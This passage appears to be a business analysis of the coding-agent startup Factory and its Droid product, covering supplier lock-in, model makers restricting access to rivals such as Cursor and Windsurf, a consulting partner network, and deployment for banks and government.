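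Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, connects to Amazon's other cloud services. One of them simulates attacks to confirm security flaws and can then have Kiro or Claude Code fix them. Google is exploring a version of its agent, Jules, that would watch a code base continuously instead of waiting for someone to give it a task. Both companies can sell these agents to customers whose software and data they already host.

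### The case for independence

Grinberg thinks large companies will choose Factory because they don't want one supplier to control something so important. He told Sequoia Capital that they learned this from cloud providers, which would offer a cheap three-year contract, then charge ten times as much at renewal, when moving to a competitor would have taken two years. He also said AI labs are riskier suppliers than cloud providers because of their internal fights and disputes with governments.

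Suppose a company pays its supplier $1 million a year, and switching to a competitor that charges the same would cost $5 million. Over a new three-year contract, the supplier can charge a total of almost $8 million before switching becomes cheaper. A tenfold price increase would bring the total to $30 million, which the customer would accept only if switching cost more than $27 million. Grinberg named no customer that had faced such an increase, so his tenfold figure may be exaggerated, but the danger he described is real.

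The comparison with coding agents is weaker, because a company's code normally stays in its own repository. A developer can install Codex and use it on the same code that Claude Code was editing an hour earlier. Switching is harder for a company that has built many automated jobs around one agent. If it has 500 jobs and each takes four hours to adapt and test, the switch takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one engineer. If those jobs ran in Droid, the company could change the model and keep the rest. Testing might still take an hour per job, or 500 hours. At $100 an hour, the company would save $150,000, which is useful, but a large bank wouldn't choose a coding agent for that reason alone.

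The ability to switch matters more when a model disappears without warning. In June 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos and Fable models, then suspended access after the US government raised security concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investor Menlo Turns 50 and Raises $3 Billion* (2026). Florian Douetteau, who runs the AI software company Dataiku, told Goldman that restrictions on Fable led customers around the world to rethink their dependence on one supplier. He said the head of technology at one Fortune 500 company learned late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might be gone by Monday. Such a company would be much better off with a tool that already supported several other models.

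Like Factory, Cursor and GitHub support models from several companies. Businesses can also get routing from OpenRouter, Not Diamond or LiteLLM, and Goldman reports that Salesforce and Databricks are building it into their AI products. Choice of models is therefore a weaker reason to buy Droid than it was in 2025.

No model maker controls Factory, which is unusual among its rivals and gives it less reason to favor one company's models. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, owns Cursor, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own models. Cognition is the main rival that can make a similar claim, although it also trains models for Devin.

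### When model makers restrict access

On August 28, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes OpenAI as saying it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, given its experience with Elon Musk's other companies. OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed, 76 days. It also ruled out giving Cursor its next model, Astra, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*.

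Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of the tool's traffic and that he was trying to resolve the dispute. The reports date from late August and early September, so they don't show whether the cutoff went ahead. Even if it did, developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts or going through a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon.

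According to AI Central, Anthropic had similarly restricted Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Windsurf, a code editor, later became part of Cognition. In August 2025, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal tests before a major launch.

In all three cases, the customer was an AI lab, belonged to a company that made models, or seemed likely to be bought by one. None lost access just for selling a successful coding agent, which suggests Factory is fairly safe while it stays independent. But Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. Droid competes with Claude Code, and Anthropic would have a strong position in any dispute about what the rule covers.

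Losing a supplier could also hurt Factory more than it hurt Cursor. Claude did the planning and coding by default when Factory launched Missions, which suggests Factory relies on it heavily. If Claude handled 40% of Factory's work, a cutoff would affect eight times the share that OpenAI's cutoff affected at Cursor. Factory could move that work to other models, but it would have to explain to customers why Claude was available in Claude Code but not in Droid. Customers who use their own model accounts would have some protection, as Cursor's did.

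Competition between the labs makes any one of them less likely to cut Factory off. When OpenAI announced that it was leaving Cursor, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, even though Cursor competes with Claude Code and now belongs to another model maker. A lab that stopped selling to Factory would lose the revenue, probably much of it to a competitor.

Grinberg hopes that model makers will one day bid for each task that Factory's router hands out, an idea he described to Sequoia. Each bid would set a fixed price, and a test would determine whether the work succeeded. A lab that bid too low would bear the loss. This would give Factory much more power over its suppliers, but Factory would need to control enough work for the labs to want to bid. Grinberg expects pricing by results to arrive only in the 2030s.

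The Cursor case also affects who could buy Factory. Model makers may pay the most for a coding tool, because they can use it to sell their models and learn from its data. But if one bought Factory, other labs might stop supplying it with models, and customers would lose the independence they had paid for. Customers worried about this could ask for a contract that lets them leave if Factory is sold.

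Menlo Ventures now has stakes in both Factory and Anthropic. PYMNTS reports that Menlo has put $1 billion into Anthropic, and that the two companies started a $100 million fund for AI startups in 2024. Menlo could help Factory in a disagreement with Anthropic, but a 1% rise in the value of its $14 billion Anthropic stake would be worth $140 million, as much as a 2.8% stake in Factory at the September valuation. If Anthropic could gain by squeezing Factory on price, Menlo would have little financial reason to object.

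### Would customers depend on Factory instead?

Grady asked Grinberg whether customers who chose Factory to avoid depending on a model maker were becoming locked in to Factory instead. Grinberg replied that the automations and "skills" (reusable instructions for particular jobs) that Factory helps customers create stay in the customers' code bases. He said Factory does not keep knowledge about a customer's organization to itself, so customers could leave and take that work with them if Droid fell behind.

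Factory helped develop AGENTS.md, an open format for the instructions that a project gives to coding agents, according to Plushcap's *August 2026 Summaries* (2026). A company that writes its rules in that format can use them with other agents that support it. But a company can own its instructions without being able to run them elsewhere. To move an automation that starts a Mission, for example, it would need another system that can plan the work, run several agents and check the results.

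The products Factory has released since June suggest which things would be easy to move and which would not:

| What the customer has built | What happens if it leaves |
|---|---|
| Instructions and skills | The files stay in its code base, though a new agent may interpret them differently |
| Automations | The files stay, but the company must adapt and test them on another system |
| Routing | Written rules are easy to copy, but Factory's adjustments from past results are not |
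| Permissions, credentials and spending limits | Administrators must set them up again for each team |
| Connections to Slack, Salesforce and other tools | The company must reconnect and approve them |
| Records of how AI use affected delivery times | The company may lose the history unless it can export it |
| Staff training | Engineers must learn a new tool |

Leaving Factory would become harder as a customer used more of its software factory, because the parts share the same agent, router and knowledge of the organization. In June, Grinberg and Reyes promised that the resulting capability would stay with the customer. But a company that left would have to replace all of those parts, or connect separate products that share information less easily.

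Two of Factory's selling points, easy exit and a connected system, therefore conflict. If customers can leave easily, Grinberg's answer to Grady is right, but a rival with a better or cheaper agent can take them. If the connected system makes leaving hard, Factory's revenue is safer, but customers have the problem they were trying to avoid. Factory is probably somewhere in between, since its customers can keep their code and instructions but would have months of work to replace a full software factory.

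Before signing a large contract, a customer could test how hard it would be to switch by moving ten typical automations to another agent and recording how long it takes.

### Selling through consulting firms

On August 19, Factory announced its partner network and committed $100 million to it, half as much as it raised the following month. *The Software Factory* (Kobe, 2026) describes a network that starts with consulting firms and systems integrators and may later include cloud providers, software companies and AI labs. The money covers training, deployment, joint products and marketing. Factory has not said how long it will take to spend the money.

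Strategists in the partner network work out where a company could use Factory, estimate the benefits and run early trials. Partner engineers then join the customer's teams to install the system, train staff and modernize old software. Factory pays for the strategists' work at customers that qualify, which makes it easier for a cautious company to start. Because of this subsidy, growth in trials would be weak evidence of demand until customers began paying.

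Factory needs this help because, by Kobe's estimate, writing code is only about 20% of the work of producing software. To save more than that, a company has to change how it plans, tests and approves software, and consulting firms already do that kind of work. Kobe cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that teams using AI across the whole process become 25 to 30% more productive, far less than the speedups Factory advertised in 2025.

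Wipro (2026), an Indian consulting company and early partner, said in January that it would give Factory's software to tens of thousands of its engineers and include it in services for banks, hospitals, manufacturers and retailers. Like Nvidia, Wipro owns shares in Factory, through its investment arm, so its decision is weaker evidence of Droid's quality. By June, Factory was listing Wipro and Blackstone, another investor, among the companies using a software factory.

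Consulting firms have mixed incentives. A firm that charges $50 an hour would earn $500,000 from a migration that takes 10,000 hours. If Droid halves the hours, the firm's revenue falls to $250,000 unless it charges for the result. Kobe expects firms to start charging for results, but those that still bill by the hour have a reason to adopt Droid slowly.

Competition from the labs may push consulting firms toward Factory. Kobe notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are each putting billions into their own service businesses. A consulting firm might prefer not to rely on software from a company that also wants to advise its clients. But the firms can offer several agents, and Factory has announced no exclusive agreement with any of them.

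Factory deliberately kept its first group of partners small and invitation-only. If the network works, Factory could reach many more companies without hiring thousands of people. Cognition is also building its sales operation, under Chris Degnan, a former Factory adviser who was Snowflake's first salesperson. Huxiu argues that experience like his is harder for a coding startup to find than money.

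### Banks and governments

Factory's strongest advantage is with organizations that cannot send their code outside their own networks. Claude Code and Codex normally depend on models hosted by Anthropic, OpenAI or a large cloud provider, but Droid can run with open-weight models on a network with no outside connection. Sacra believes competitors that designed their products for the cloud will find this hard to match.

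In August Factory also described controls for companies with many divisions. According to Plushcap's summary, a customer can have one contract but give each subsidiary its own users, approved models, spending limits and data location. A bank could let its website team use Claude through Factory's cloud while limiting its payments team to models on the bank's own machines. Factory has opened a New York office partly to serve financial companies.

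Customers with isolated networks can also choose a free, open-source harness such as OpenCode and run it with the same open-weight models. Factory would have to justify its price with Missions, security controls and support, because it would offer no better choice of models and its router does not work on those networks.

Amazon has an advantage with government agencies that are willing to use the cloud. Amazon's Kiro holds FedRAMP High authorization, a US approval for cloud services that handle sensitive federal data. Sacra lists three security and management certifications for Factory but no FedRAMP authorization. Agencies can run Droid entirely on their own network without that authorization, so lacking it would mainly limit Factory's sales of hosted services to government.
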